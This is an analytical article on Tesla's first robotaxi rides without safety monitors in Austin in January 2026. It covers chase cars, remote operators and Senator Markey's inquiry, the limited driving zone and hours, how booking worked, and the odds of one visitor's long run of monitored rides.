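Removing the monitors also doesn't eliminate staff costs. *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (刘, 2026) quotes the finance chief of Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, who said ground crews and remote operators account for much of the cost of running robotaxis, along with items such as charging, insurance and parking. He argued that cheap cars give a company little advantage unless it also lowers these running costs. Tesla's relatively cheap cars will therefore help it much less if it only moves its monitors to a control room.

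The other drawback was that riders got an uneven service. Someone who booked in late January might get a car with nobody in front, one with a monitor in the passenger seat or one with a monitor at the wheel. This mattered little to people who just wanted to get across town, but anyone who had come to Austin to try a driverless Tesla might have made the trip for nothing.

Splitting the fleet also made it less efficient. Monitored cars could serve any trip in the service area, but unsupervised cars couldn't serve trips that left their smaller zone, even when they were the closest available. This would barely matter in a fleet of thousands, but Tesla had so few cars on the road that the app often had none available, and restricting where some of them could go made the shortage slightly worse.

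## Who was watching the cars that had no monitor?

On the first day, Tesla employees in other Teslas followed at least one of the unsupervised cars, and quite possibly all of them. Six days later, Tesla said it had stopped doing this. Control-room staff could still help the cars and, as a last resort, drive them slowly by remote control. Tesla has not disclosed how often they do either.

### The chase cars of 22 January

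The main evidence is a video by Joe Tegtmeyer, who rode in an unsupervised car that Thursday. According to BGR, he points out a "chase car" behind a Model Y and says, "I think they're using that for validation." Tegtmeyer is a keen Tesla supporter, so he had no obvious reason to invent a detail that made the launch look less impressive.

News outlets disagree about what the video shows. Electrek's *Tesla didn’t remove the Robotaxi ‘safety monitor’* (2026) describes two robotaxis, each followed closely by a black Tesla, while Futurism's *Guardian Angel* describes two black Teslas behind a single red robotaxi. Either could be right, since outsiders put the number of unsupervised cars at one or two.

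The evidence is narrower than the number of articles suggests. The Drive and Futurism both credit Electrek and point to Tegtmeyer's video. Levin wrote more cautiously that a chase car appeared to follow the taxi in one rider's video, probably the same one. The clip that Musk shared shows the inside of the car, so it doesn't help establish whether a chase car was following.

One video can't show whether Tesla followed every ride. Gizmodo asked the company whether a chase car had been used on any rides for paying customers, but Tesla had not replied when the article was published.

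The video also can't show what the people in the chase car could do. Electrek wrote that they were "undoubtedly" safety monitors, ready to intervene. But they would have needed a wireless control to stop the car in front, and nobody outside Tesla has shown that they had one.

Even with a stop button, staff in a following car would have been worse placed than a monitor in the robotaxi's front seat. At 30 miles per hour, a car that keeps a two-second gap is 88 feet behind, and the robotaxi blocks part of its view of the road. Without a stop button, the staff could still have recorded the robotaxi's driving, called the control room, or walked up to the robotaxi and moved it if it got stuck.

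An Electrek reader pointed out that if the chase car was also running FSD with only one person inside, that person had to supervise two cars at once. Both cars might also make the same mistake in the same place, since they would be running similar software. This is speculation, because it isn't known how many people were in the chase cars or whether they were driving by hand.

### Tesla's reply on 28 January

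On the earnings call, Musk described the first rides without monitors and then volunteered that "as of maybe yesterday or so, we actually don't even have a chase car," according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Elluswamy later said that the service was continuing "without any rear car." Tesla's head of investor relations skipped a shareholder's question about chase cars because the executives had "already covered" it.

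These answers confirmed that the chase cars had existed and implied that Tesla had used them for only about five days, during which an ice storm interrupted the service. The Drive had predicted that the monitors would "remain in tow" for as long as FSD sometimes needed human help, but that now looked wrong.

Tesla gave no reason for dropping the chase cars and didn't mention any test the robotaxis had passed. It may have planned from the start to follow the robotaxis for only a few days, or it may have wanted to tell investors that the chase cars were gone.

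Outsiders could hardly check the claim that week, because riders looking for an unsupervised car struggled to find one. After Robotaxi Tracker's count of unsupervised cars had peaked at eight, Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* still suggested that staff might be tailing the cars, but it cited no new sighting.

The best outside evidence that Tesla stopped using chase cars comes from Electrek, a critic of the company. On 31 March, its article *Tesla expands unsupervised ‘Robotaxi’ area in Austin* described the chase cars as something from "earlier in the program" and said the supervision now appeared to be remote. Electrek would have had good reason to report a chase car if it had known of one. Tesla therefore probably did stop using them, at least routinely, though Musk is the only source for the exact date.

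### How people help a driverless car from a distance

In remote supervision, the car sends live video and other data over a wireless network to an employee in a control room. The employee might watch the car throughout its trip, or connect only when it asks for help. Only continuous watching gives the employee a chance to catch a mistake that the car hasn't noticed.

Remote operators usually help a car by giving it advice. Motional, a robotaxi developer, gave an example in one of seven company letters to Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who began investigating remote operators in February 2026. When something blocks a car at a pickup point, the car stops safely and sends the control room a proposed plan. An employee can approve the plan or suggest another, such as changing lanes twice to get past. The car's software carries out the suggestion only if it determines that doing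 so is safe.

In the same set of letters, Aurora (2026), which makes self-driving trucks, compared its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. The remote staff can't steer or brake a truck, and if nobody answers a truck's request for help, it is supposed to bring itself to a safe stop.

Remote driving is different because the employee steers, brakes and accelerates, which makes any delay in the link much more dangerous. The picture is already out of date when it reaches the control room, and the employee's command takes more time to reach the car. Motional's figures were 300 milliseconds for the picture and 80 for the command, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

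Markey's staff cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car travels about 4 feet in that time at 10 miles per hour, and about 13 feet at 30. Some delays can also be much longer than the average. May Mobility, another self-driving company, reported a usual delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds but a worst case of 500. Such delays are less of a problem when remote workers only advise the car, since its own software continues to monitor the road.

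### What Tesla told the Senate

Before Markey's investigation, outsiders knew little about Tesla's control room. Electrek had noticed steering wheels in the background of a photo Tesla released, and warned on launch day that a human might still be guiding an empty car.

Tesla's letter of 26 March confirmed that its staff can drive the cars remotely. They may do so only after every other kind of help has failed, and the car won't go faster than 10 miles per hour under their control. Tesla wrote in one answer that staff can take over at 2 miles per hour or less, and in another that the car must be stationary. If Tesla described its system accurately and the same limits applied in January, no one in Austin was secretly driving passengers across the city by remote control.

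More often, the staff advise the car or change its path. They can also move it a short distance forwards or backwards, lock or unlock the doors, restart its systems and change its destination. If a rider asks for help, the staff can talk to them through the car.

Tesla wrote that its operators watch a queue of help requests and "do not connect to vehicles at will." Its software assigns them to a car when the car or a rider needs help. They work from Austin and Palo Alto, California, and the Palo Alto team backs up the Austin service. A typical shift has seven and a half hours of active work. Operators must have held a US driver's licence for at least three years.

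A remote operator is a much weaker safeguard than a monitor in the car. An operator who connects only on request, and can take the controls only when the car has almost stopped, can't prevent a sudden collision at normal speed. The letter's examples of remote commands don't include an emergency stop, though Tesla may not have listed every command. If the letter covers everyone involved, then once the chase cars had gone, only the passengers could have tried to stop a car that was making a mistake it hadn't detected.

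But Tesla may have had other employees watching the cars in January. The letter describes the staff who answered help requests two months after the launch, and it doesn't rule out that others could see the video. With only one or two unsupervised cars, Tesla could easily have assigned someone to watch each one continuously. In March, Electrek believed that Tesla was monitoring the cars remotely, but it didn't explain why.

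Markey had also asked how often staff stepped in, how long the delay was, how many cars each operator handled, and whether remote help had contributed to any crashes. Tesla did not answer these questions and said that the remaining information would reveal trade secrets. It named its two control centres but did not say how many people were in them, which Markey had also asked.

Two cars had crashed in Austin while remote operators were driving them. The crashes became public in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash descriptions in federal records, according to Electrek (2026). In July 2025, an operator drove a car up a curb and into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026, another operator drove a car into a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour. Electrek reported a third such crash, in Houston, in July 2026.

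Both cars that crashed in Austin had a monitor behind the wheel and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Oddly, the monitors asked for remote help when they could presumably have driven round the problem themselves. Tesla may have been practising for cars with nobody inside. The crashes show why the speed limit is sensible, and that a person who takes over when a car has trouble can make things worse.

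### How Waymo's remote staff compare

Waymo told Markey that its remote staff never drive the cars. They answer questions from the cars' software, which can reject their advice and usually solves the problem before anyone replies. Waymo has a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but by February it had used it only in training.

About 70 of these agents are on duty at any time for some 3,000 Waymo cars, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) also reported. That is one agent for every 43 cars, so the agents can't be watching every car all the time. The cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for each hour that an agent works.

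That ratio is plausible for a service that gives help on request. In 2023 Cruise, then a rival robotaxi company, said its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time, according to Teslarati's *Cruise CEO explains robotaxi fleet’s human remote assistance system*. At that rate, one person could cover 25 to 50 cars if no requests overlapped. We can't do a similar calculation for Tesla because it hasn't published its staffing or how often its cars request help.

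Waymo was more open than Tesla about its staffing and delays, but it also refused to say how often its remote agents help. About half of them work in the Philippines, where the typical one-way delay is 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for those in the US. Waymo's software has the final decision, but federal investigators found that one of its cars illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information.

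Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies, and none would say how often remote staff help their cars. On 31 March, his office announced that he had asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator, to investigate (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). His report criticized Tesla in particular for withholding the figure, because Tesla lets its remote staff drive the cars.

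### Were the cars really unsupervised?

Electrek argued on launch day that Tesla had simply moved the safety monitor to another car rather than removing it. In its view, a car is unsupervised only if it can drive safely without a human ready to intervene. A chase car behind every robotaxi would also be too expensive for a large service, since it requires at least as many employees as a monitor in every robotaxi, plus a second vehicle.

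The argument about cost is right, but it matters only if Tesla meant to keep the chase cars. Following a new driverless car for a few days can be defended as ordinary caution. Tegtmeyer's guess that the chase car was there "for validation" fits this, and BGR noted at the time that it might not be there on later rides. Electrek itself accepted that the arrangement was "certainly" temporary, and objected mainly to Musk announcing the rides without mentioning the second car.

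That objection is fair, because most people who read Musk's post would have wanted to know that employees were following the cars. Electrek's comparison with Waymo is less convincing. Waymo had already driven more than 100 million miles without anyone at the wheel, so its lack of chase cars by then is weak evidence of how much caution Tesla needed on its first day.

The monitor had just "moved" only if the chase-car staff could stop the robotaxi. They would then still have been supervising it, but from a worse position. If they could only watch and help afterwards, the robotaxi was carrying passengers without human backup, which would make Tesla's word "unsupervised" more accurate than its critics allowed and the launch riskier.

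By the same test, a Level 4 car may get advice from the control room when it is stuck, but it can't depend on someone there watching a screen to catch its mistakes. Tesla's letter describes the first arrangement, which would make its cars unsupervised in roughly the same sense as Waymo's, apart from the remote driving.

Tesla told Markey that it had run a "fully autonomous" service in Austin since June 2025, but that period includes the months when every car carried a monitor, so the phrase isn't strong evidence of how much the cars relied on staff. The number of times staff stepped in per thousand miles would be much better evidence. That rate can't be calculated from the federal crash reports, because they include a remote-driving session only if it ended in a crash.

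## Where could the unsupervised cars drive, and who could book one?

In January 2026 the unsupervised cars drove only in a small part of south Austin, almost certainly stayed off freeways, and probably stopped for the day by mid-afternoon. Nearly anyone with an iPhone could book a Tesla robotaxi in the city, but riders could not specifically request a car without a safety monitor.

### Two maps of Austin

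Tesla's app shows riders a map of the whole service area. Electrek has put the area's size at the June 2025 launch at both about 20 and around 30 square miles. Tesla enlarged it in July, early August, late August and late October, according to Teslarati dates quoted in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Expands Unsupervised Robotaxi Service To Whole Austin Metro Area* (2026). The October expansion took the area from 170 to 243 square miles, Teslarati reported, and it stayed that size until June 2026.

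By the January launch, the service area had grown to 243 square miles, eight to twelve times its original size, but the fleet had grown more slowly. The service started with ten cars in 20 to 30 square miles, or one car for every two to three square miles. By January it had about 45 cars, or one for every five and a half square miles. Waymo had more than 100 cars covering 90 square miles of Austin by March, according to Electrek, or more than one per square mile.

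The unsupervised zone, where cars could drive without a monitor, was much smaller than the full service area. Until June, it covered only "a small part of South Austin", according to Electrek's *Tesla expands ‘Robotaxi’ to entire Austin metro* (2026). Tesla had already widened the zone slightly at the end of March, so it was even smaller in January. Elluswamy's announcement mentioned only "Austin", and Supercar Blondie wrongly took this to mean that Tesla was introducing the rides "across Austin".

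No reliable figure for the zone's size or boundaries in January seems to be public. The best clue is Tesla's later unsupervised launches in other cities. In April it opened in Houston with an area of roughly 24 square miles and in Dallas with one about as large, according to Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026). The original service area in south Austin was also about that size, and Tesla's cars had been carrying passengers there for seven months by January. So the January zone may have covered 10 to 30 square miles, but this is only a guess.

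A zone of 24 square miles would be a tenth of the service area, but it was less useful to riders than that fraction suggests because trips had to both start and end inside it. If pickups and destinations were spread evenly and independently across the service area, only one trip in a hundred would qualify. The true share was probably higher, since real trips are mostly short and cluster in busy districts. Still, a rider in the middle of the zone could not take an unsupervised car to a destination north of it.

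### Hours, freeways and weather

The unsupervised cars also worked shorter hours than the rest of the fleet. They first ran in the evening on 4 May 2026, when Robotaxi Tracker noted that unsupervised operation in Austin had previously "ended mid-afternoon". Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi service in Austin achieves monumental new accomplishment* (2026), which quotes the post, describes the old limit as daylight hours. That overstates how late the cars ran, because the sun sets in Austin at about 6 p.m. in late January and after 8 p.m. in early May.

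The mid-afternoon limit probably applied from the January launch, though the post doesn't give a start date. Tesla is unlikely to have started with longer hours and then cut them while widening the zone. The first rides also fit the limit, since Musk and Elluswamy had both announced them by 1:38 p.m.

Monitored cars ran much later, though accounts of their hours conflict. Robotaxi Tracker dates round-the-clock service from 11 December 2025. *Tesla Robotaxi Hours Cut to 10 PM* (2026), a blog post by the vendor Basenor, gives the hours as 6 a.m. to 2 a.m. from September 2025 until a cut in August 2026. *特斯拉Robotaxi下月冲24小时* (2026), by the Chinese commentator AI唱反调, gives the same hours for the period just before the August cut. Tesla may have tried all-night service and then dropped it. On either account, if the unsupervised cars ran from 6 a.m. to 3 p.m., they were unavailable for more than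 half of the service's daily hours.

Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras alone, which is a good reason to keep the unsupervised ones off the road after dark. Teslarati lists headlight glare, poor contrast around pedestrians and lane markings, and changes in exposure as problems for them at night. Musk was still citing darkness in October 2026, when the Austin service closed at 11 p.m. He wrote that Tesla was "literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark", in a post quoted in Potter's *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*.

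But the cars stopped in mid-afternoon, well before dark, and Tesla hasn't said why. It may have wanted to avoid rush hour, or to fit the service into one working day for its staff. A remote operator typically works seven and a half active hours per shift, which would roughly cover a service that ran from early morning to mid-afternoon.

Freeways were almost certainly off limits too. Tesla put the monitor behind the wheel for any trip with highway driving, and the unsupervised cars had no employee inside to take that seat. Tesla opened highways, including Interstate 35, to unsupervised cars only with the June 2026 expansion, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Unsupervised Robotaxis Hit All of Austin in Massive Expansion* (2026). The same expansion added Austin's airport, so unsupervised cars apparently didn't pick up passengers there in January.

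The rain and fog limits for cars without a safety monitor aren't public. An ice storm interrupted the service two days after the January launch, and in May Teslarati still listed driving in varied weather as something to come.

### Why Tesla started with a small zone

A self-driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, which can include places, hours, types of road and weather. In Texas in January, no agency had to approve these conditions, although Teslarati defines the domain as the conditions in which the system is "approved to operate safely". Tesla set the limits itself and could change them at any time.

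Most robotaxi companies start with tight limits. Before Tesla's first launch, Fortune (2025) listed the usual ones: boundaries on where the cars can go, bans on highway driving, employees in the passenger or back seat, and a restricted list of customers, such as friends and family.

On the January earnings call, Musk said Tesla limited where the cars could drive because cities have odd intersections where people often crash, and it wanted to be sure that FSD could handle them. His example was the intersection of Wilshire and Santa Monica boulevards in Los Angeles, which he guessed had about 20 traffic lights. He added that Tesla would reduce the monitoring in proportion to the safety of each new software version, according to MarketBeat.

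A small zone makes that kind of checking much faster. Suppose Tesla wants to be 95% confident that its cars fail at a given intersection less than once in 1,000 passes. It then needs about 3,000 passes in a row without a failure. If the monitored fleet is spread over the whole service area and crosses that intersection ten times a day, this takes 300 days. If Tesla concentrates the same driving in a tenth of the area, the cars cross it about 100 times a day and finish in a month. (The numbers of passes per day are invented, and a new version of the software might mean starting again.)

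Driving the same streets repeatedly helps less with dangers that could turn up anywhere, such as a child running out between parked cars. A small zone reduces those risks mainly by limiting how many cars are on the road and how many miles they drive. It also keeps the cars close together, so staff can quickly reach one that gets stuck.

But the small zone casts doubt on Musk's larger claim that Tesla can expand quickly because millions of its customers' cars could become self-driving with a software update. On the same January call, he said that FSD "is 100% unsupervised". If Tesla had to validate the software at particular intersections before removing the monitor, then the software was not yet ready to drive unsupervised wherever a customer's car might go, as Musk more or less conceded in his answer about intersections.

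Electrek dismissed the June 2026 expansion as "drawing a bigger box on a map", which is easy to do. That criticism fits the service area better than the unsupervised zone. Tesla can mostly rely on a monitor in the car to handle a difficult new intersection, but without one it has to be fairly sure beforehand that the car can handle it. This is presumably why the service area grew so much sooner than the unsupervised zone.

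### From invitations to an open app

Tesla's service was invitation-only at first, but in early September 2025 the company announced that its app was "now available to all". Anyone with an iPhone could then download it and join a waitlist, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Says Its Robotaxi App Now Open to Public Riders* (2025). Waits varied widely. Business Insider got access after about three hours, according to Engadget's *Anyone can now download Tesla's iOS Robotaxi app* (2025), and a reporter in the Bay Area could book within minutes, according to NewsNation's *Tesla Robotaxi app opens to the public*. Others who had joined the list in September were still on it ten weeks later.

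Around 18 November, Tesla gave Robotaxi app access to people who had been waiting for it. Molla, who was one of them, wrote in *Tesla's Robotaxi app is now actually "open to all"* that people with an iPhone in Austin or the Bay Area could now get a ride. According to Tesla North's *Tesla Robotaxi Access Just Went Public on iOS* (2025), new users reported that they no longer had to wait for approval. Some were in Canada, where the app worked but there were no cars to book.

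Reports from January contradict this. Hawkins wrote in The Verge article *Tesla is finally doing unsupervised robotaxi rides* that neither the Austin nor the Bay Area service was fully open to the public and that both used waitlists. TechYes reported much the same.

The Verge was almost certainly out of date. In Tesla's *Get Started With Robotaxi*, published before the January launch, a new user downloads the app, signs in with a Tesla account (which anyone can create) and enters a destination. There is no step for joining a list or waiting for approval. The page does invite people who live outside the service area to sign up for news of when the service reaches them. Tesla's App Store description, in a copy kept by Mergeek, has the same steps and invitation.

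A missing step on a help page is fairly weak evidence by itself, since companies often leave out inconvenient details. It is more convincing alongside Molla's experience and the reports from new users in November. Hawkins gives no example of anyone who was still on a waitlist, and if there was one, Tesla would have had to bring it back after abolishing it two months earlier.

New users in January did face a shortage of cars. Molla reported in *Tesla Robotaxi demand outpacing supply in Austin and San Francisco* that in the week the app opened up, many people who tried to book got the message "High service demand. Please come back later", and others saw waits of 40 minutes or more. The shortage continued in December, when McKanna found the Austin service unavailable more often than not. When the message appeared, no one could book, whether they had joined that morning or in June, though someone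 who kept getting it could reasonably have felt that they were on a waitlist.

Android users couldn't book at all, because Tesla had made the app only for iPhones. An Android version had appeared by August 2026.

### How a booking worked

Riders entered a destination inside the service area in the app, which showed a fare and an estimated wait. After they confirmed, Tesla's system assigned a car and gave them its licence plate number. They could still change the destination while the car was on its way.

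When the car arrived, the rider checked the plate, got in, fastened the seat belt and tapped "Start". During the trip they could contact support or ask the car to pull over or stop. According to Tesla's August 2026 instructions, a car waits seven minutes at the pickup point, after which Tesla may cancel the ride. It is unclear whether this limit applied in January.

None of these steps let the rider choose between a car with a monitor and one without. The only map the instructions mention shows the whole service area, so a rider who wanted an unsupervised car had no official way to find out which streets it could use. In March, two months after the unsupervised rides began, Tesla's App Store description still didn't mention them.

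Riders could not tell from the word "autonomous" in the app whether an employee would be in the car. The description uses "autonomous service" for Austin and "non-autonomous rides" for the Bay Area, where a driver sat at the wheel. Tesla had explained in September that a ride with nobody in the driver's seat counted as autonomous, according to Asianet Newsable. By that definition, an ordinary Austin trip with a monitor in the passenger seat was already autonomous.

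A rider's only possible hint was the licence plate, which they could look up on Robotaxi Tracker to see whether anyone had reported the car driving without a monitor. This can't have helped much in the first week, when volunteers had identified only one or two such cars. Most riders must have found out by looking at the front seats when the car pulled up.

Riders who wanted a monitor couldn't request one in advance either, though they could refuse to get in and book again. With so few unsupervised cars, this would rarely have come up in January. But it is arguably a more serious problem than a fan wasting an afternoon trying to get an unsupervised car, because a nervous passenger has to make a decision about safety at the kerb.

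### Were the rides "randomly selected"?

Musk called the first trips without a monitor "randomly selected", but the selection could have been random only among trips that an unsupervised car was able to serve. That excluded trips that left the zone, used a freeway or started in the evening.

Even among those, Tesla may not have assigned cars at random. The simplest way to run a mixed fleet is to send whichever suitable car can get there soonest. This would seem random to riders, who don't know which cars are nearby. Tesla hasn't published how its system assigns cars, so we can't tell whether it did this or chose at random.

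Gizmodo suspected that Tesla was giving preview rides to "extremely loyal Tesla influencers" and that ordinary customers might not be getting any. The first two known riders, a former Tesla engineer and a devoted supporter, fit that suspicion. Tesla could easily have favoured them, because every rider signs in with an account.

But the first known riders would probably have been fans even if Tesla had treated everyone alike. Enthusiasts were booking one ride after another, hoping for a car with nobody in the front seat, and they post a video when they get one. Other riders might take the same trip and tell nobody. Musk and Elluswamy both described the riders as paying or as customers, and there is no direct evidence that Tesla picked them by name. To find out whether Tesla favored supporters, outsiders would need to compare how often known supporters and other people got an unsupervised car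 for similar trips, and there were far too few rides in January for that.

### How "publicly available" could be true

Elluswamy's phrase "publicly available" was probably accurate about who could get a ride, but very misleading about how likely anyone was to get one.

Any iPhone owner in Austin could have ridden in an unsupervised car, but there were so few cars that almost none did on a given day. If two cars each worked nine hours a day and gave two rides an hour, which is a generous estimate, they would have given 36 rides a day in a city of about a million people.

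Tesla left the app open to everyone and restricted the cars. Fortune described other companies offering rides only to a short list of customers. If Tesla had done the same, those customers would have known what they were getting, and each would have had a good chance of a ride. Open booking brings a wider mix of passengers and trips, which tests the service better than a group of friends would. It also let Tesla announce a public service while it was running one or two cars.

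Tesla did the same in Houston that April. It said anyone with the app inside the service area could hail a ride, and Robotaxi Tracker counted two cars.

Elluswamy could have prevented most of the confusion by adding that riders couldn't request an unsupervised car. This restriction stopped mattering much in Austin only in August, when Tesla was no longer sending out monitored cars there, judging by the logged rides that The Next Web reported.

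## Why did visiting riders struggle to get an unsupervised car?

In late January Tesla had only one or two unsupervised cars in Austin, and they ran for short hours in a small part of the city, so even a determined visitor could ride all day without getting one. An ice storm also stopped the whole service two days after the launch. David Moss, the best-documented visitor, took 58 rides with a safety monitor before he got a ride without one. Electrek took his early failures as a sign that Tesla had scaled back or stopped the unsupervised rides. If Tesla did stop them, it was probably only for a few days.

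### David Moss's rides

Moss, a Tesla owner, travelled to Austin in the week of the launch to find a robotaxi with nobody in the front seats. Tesla later featured him on its website in *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026), which credits him with one of the first verified coast-to-coast drives on FSD in which the driver never had to take over. The trip from California to South Carolina covered more than 2,700 miles and took 2 days and 20 hours.

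Teslarati wrote the following week that some riders who had traveled to Austin for an unsupervised ride were struggling to get one. It named only Moss, who had tried 38 times over "the better part of four days" without success.

Moss's 38 "attempts" were almost certainly completed rides with a monitor in the car, rather than bookings the app had refused. A little later he posted a count of "42 Tesla Robotaxi Rides, 42 L's" (slang for losses), and Electrek reported that all 42 cars had carried a monitor. In the same post he complained that it was "tough to get a ride on the app", so he presumably had failed bookings as well, but he did not include them in his count.

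Gizmodo (2026) dates that post to Tuesday 27 January and calculates that Moss had averaged more than eight rides a day since Musk's announcement. His average was higher on the days he could ride, because Tesla had paused the service for about two days of that period. By Wednesday night he had taken 54 rides, at least 12 of them since the Tuesday post.

He got an unsupervised car after 58 monitored rides over about a week, according to Electrek's February status check. The article gives no date, but at Wednesday's pace he would have passed 58 rides on Thursday 29 January, so he probably got the unsupervised ride then or within a few days.

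Only one man's experience is recorded in detail. Electrek wrote that other riders had reported "similar experiences" but named none of them, and Gizmodo mentioned Tesla fans with small followings who were hoping to find an unsupervised car. Many visitors may well have gone home disappointed. The next visitors with a published count, the Jefferies analysts, had much better luck about a month later.

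### Few cars, a small zone and a busy app

Teslarati explained that only a handful of cars were running without monitors. That was the main reason, though a visitor's chances also depended on where and when they rode.

Tesla didn't publish the streets or hours of its unsupervised rides, so visitors had to guess where and when to book. Electrek wrote in February that the rides had kept to "a tiny corridor" along South Congress Avenue and Lamar Street. If that was also true in January, visitors who booked trips across the city, or started after lunch, would have had almost no chance of getting an unsupervised car. A visitor who knew about the corridor could have taken short trips along it all morning.

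They also had trouble getting any car at all. Electrek cited Robotaxi Tracker data showing that the Austin service was available just 19% of the time over 48 hours in February. Availability that low gives a visitor far fewer chances in a day to get an unsupervised car. Moss evidently had better availability in January, since he took a dozen rides on one Wednesday.

Moss also wrote that on every ride he saw four or five cars "mapping the area that could be on the app." If he was right about what they were doing, Tesla had more cars in Austin than it was offering to riders. Four or five cars would have added substantially to a service that probably had fewer than two dozen out at once. But mapping may have been a better use for them if it helped Tesla prepare more streets for unsupervised driving.

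The licence plate was not a reliable guide either. TeslaMagz, a Tesla fan site, describes a later case in which an Austin rider got a driverless ride in a car still labelled "supervised". Anyone who had cancelled that booking because of the label would have missed a driverless ride.

The shortage of cars continued after the winter. In June, Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026) still described long waits. Riders were no longer getting cars with a monitor by August, when The Next Web reported 170 unsupervised rides in 54 different cars.

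### The ice storm

Moss's visit also coincided with some of Austin's worst driving weather. Freezing rain was forecast from about 6 p.m. on Saturday 24 January, with up to a quarter of an inch of ice, according to the City of Austin's *Austin-Travis County Emergency Operations Center Update on Winter Storm Response* (2026). The National Weather Service expected travel to be "near impossible." The local transit agency, CapMetro, stopped all its buses and trains at 4 p.m.

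Most major roads still had ice on them at 4 a.m. on Tuesday, and CapMetro planned to restart limited service at noon, according to the City of Austin's *Overnight Winter Storm Response Updates from Austin-Travis County Emergency Operations Center* (2026). Ambulance crews had attended 64 collisions since Saturday. The City of Austin's *Winter Storm Response Operations Wind Down, City Returns to Normal Operations* (2026) reports that temperatures had reached the upper 40s and low 50s Fahrenheit by Tuesday afternoon, but that water left on the roads could freeze again overnight.

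Tesla had good reason to stop. Its robotaxis shut down even in ordinary rain, according to Electrek. Tesla paused service for two days and CapMetro for almost three, so the robotaxis probably came back while some streets were still icy.

The storm left the unsupervised cars very little time on the road in their first week. They could have run on Thursday, Friday and part of Saturday. If Tesla then kept them parked until the roads cleared around midday on Tuesday, and they stopped in mid-afternoon as usual, they had only a few hours that day.

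Electrek published its article about the missing rides on Wednesday, before Tesla's earnings call. Its evidence that unsupervised rides had not resumed after the storm therefore covered about a day when they could have run.

### How unlikely was Moss's run?

Suppose that 2 of Tesla's 45 Austin cars had no monitor and that each booking was independent and equally likely to bring any of the cars. The chance of getting a monitor on any one ride would then be 43 in 45, or about 95.6%. The chance of 42 monitored rides in a row would be about 15%, so Moss would have been unlucky, but not remarkably so.

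The result depends heavily on the share of cars or rides without a monitor. The first row of the table uses the earlier invented example, where two unsupervised cars with short hours and a small zone provided 0.9% of the rides.

| Assumed unsupervised share | Chance of 42 monitored rides in a row | Chance of 58 in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% of rides | 68% | 58% |
| 1 car in 45 | 39% | 27% |
| 2 cars in 45 | 15% | 7% |
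| 8 cars in 45 | 0.03% | 0.001% |

The same calculation gives an upper limit on the unsupervised share. If more than about 7% of draws had been unsupervised, a run of 42 monitored rides would have happened less than 5% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, the limit is therefore about 7%, or about three cars in a fleet of 45, which is barely consistent with Elluswamy's "a few unsupervised vehicles".

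These figures assume that each of Moss's rides was an independent draw, which is certainly wrong. When a rider books another trip immediately after being dropped off, the nearest free car is often the one they just left. McKanna had noticed in December that he kept getting the same car. If Moss's 42 rides amounted to only 15 independent draws, the chance that all of them had monitors rises from 15% to about 50%.

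Some of his rides also had no chance of being unsupervised. On Wednesday he wrote about fitting in one more ride "before bed", many hours after the unsupervised cars had probably stopped for the day. Rides that left the small zone couldn't be unsupervised either.

For the last five of the 42 rides in particular, an unsupervised car was probably never an option. Moss wrote that the monitor sat in the driver's seat on all five, which Gizmodo misread as applying to all 42. Tesla normally put the monitor there for freeway trips, and unsupervised cars almost certainly couldn't use freeways. Tesla may also have wanted someone at the wheel because of the ice.

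Moss's run may be just as surprising without the rides that had no chance of an unsupervised car, because his chances on the others would have been better than 2 in 45. While both unsupervised cars were out, they might have been 10% of the robotaxis on the road. If half of his 42 rides fell in those hours and inside the zone, and each had a 10% chance, the probability of missing every time is about 11%, close to the 15% from the simple calculation.

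The run is therefore weak evidence of how many unsupervised cars Tesla had. With the short hours and slow ride rate of the invented example, even eight unsupervised cars would have given only about 4% of all rides, and a rider would have had a 17% chance of missing them 42 times in a row. Moss's experience does make it very unlikely that eight unsupervised cars were working the same hours and streets as the rest of the fleet.

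Moss's 42 monitored rides are also weak evidence that Tesla had stopped the unsupervised ones. If each ride was an independent draw, he had a 15% chance of seeing only monitors with two unsupervised cars in a fleet of 45, and a 100% chance with none. That favours "none" over "two" by a factor of almost seven. But Electrek's claim concerned the days after the storm, and some of the 42 rides came before it, when unsupervised cars were definitely running. The real split isn't public, but if 20 rides came afterwards, the chance with two cars rises to 40% and the factor falls to two and a half.

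### How Teslarati, Electrek and Gizmodo read the same facts

Teslarati called Moss's trouble "understandable" with so few cars and praised the gradual rollout as "a good strategy that prioritizes safety." It was right that the small number of cars caused the trouble, but the article doesn't mention the storm or the chase cars that had followed the first rides. It also credits Tesla with "answering skeptics who said the vehicles still needed supervision", though a handful of cars that hardly anyone could find was not enough evidence to do that.

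Electrek was much harsher, writing in the headline of its 28 January article that the unsupervised robotaxis "vanish". In the text, Lambert wrote more cautiously that the arrangement appears to have been "scaled back or paused entirely." Besides Moss's rides, his evidence was that nobody had reported an unsupervised ride since the launch and that Robotaxi Tracker showed none after the restart. The last two points largely overlap, since the site learns about unsupervised rides from the people who take or see them.

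Lambert also argued that if Tesla really had unsupervised robotaxis, riders "would be posting videos constantly." That would be true of a large service, but the two cars in the invented example, which gave eight rides a day between them, would have carried perhaps 20 parties before the storm. Most people don't film their taxi rides. Still, a few more videos would have been reassuring, and the lack of them fits Lambert's suspicion that Tesla was running these cars very sparingly.

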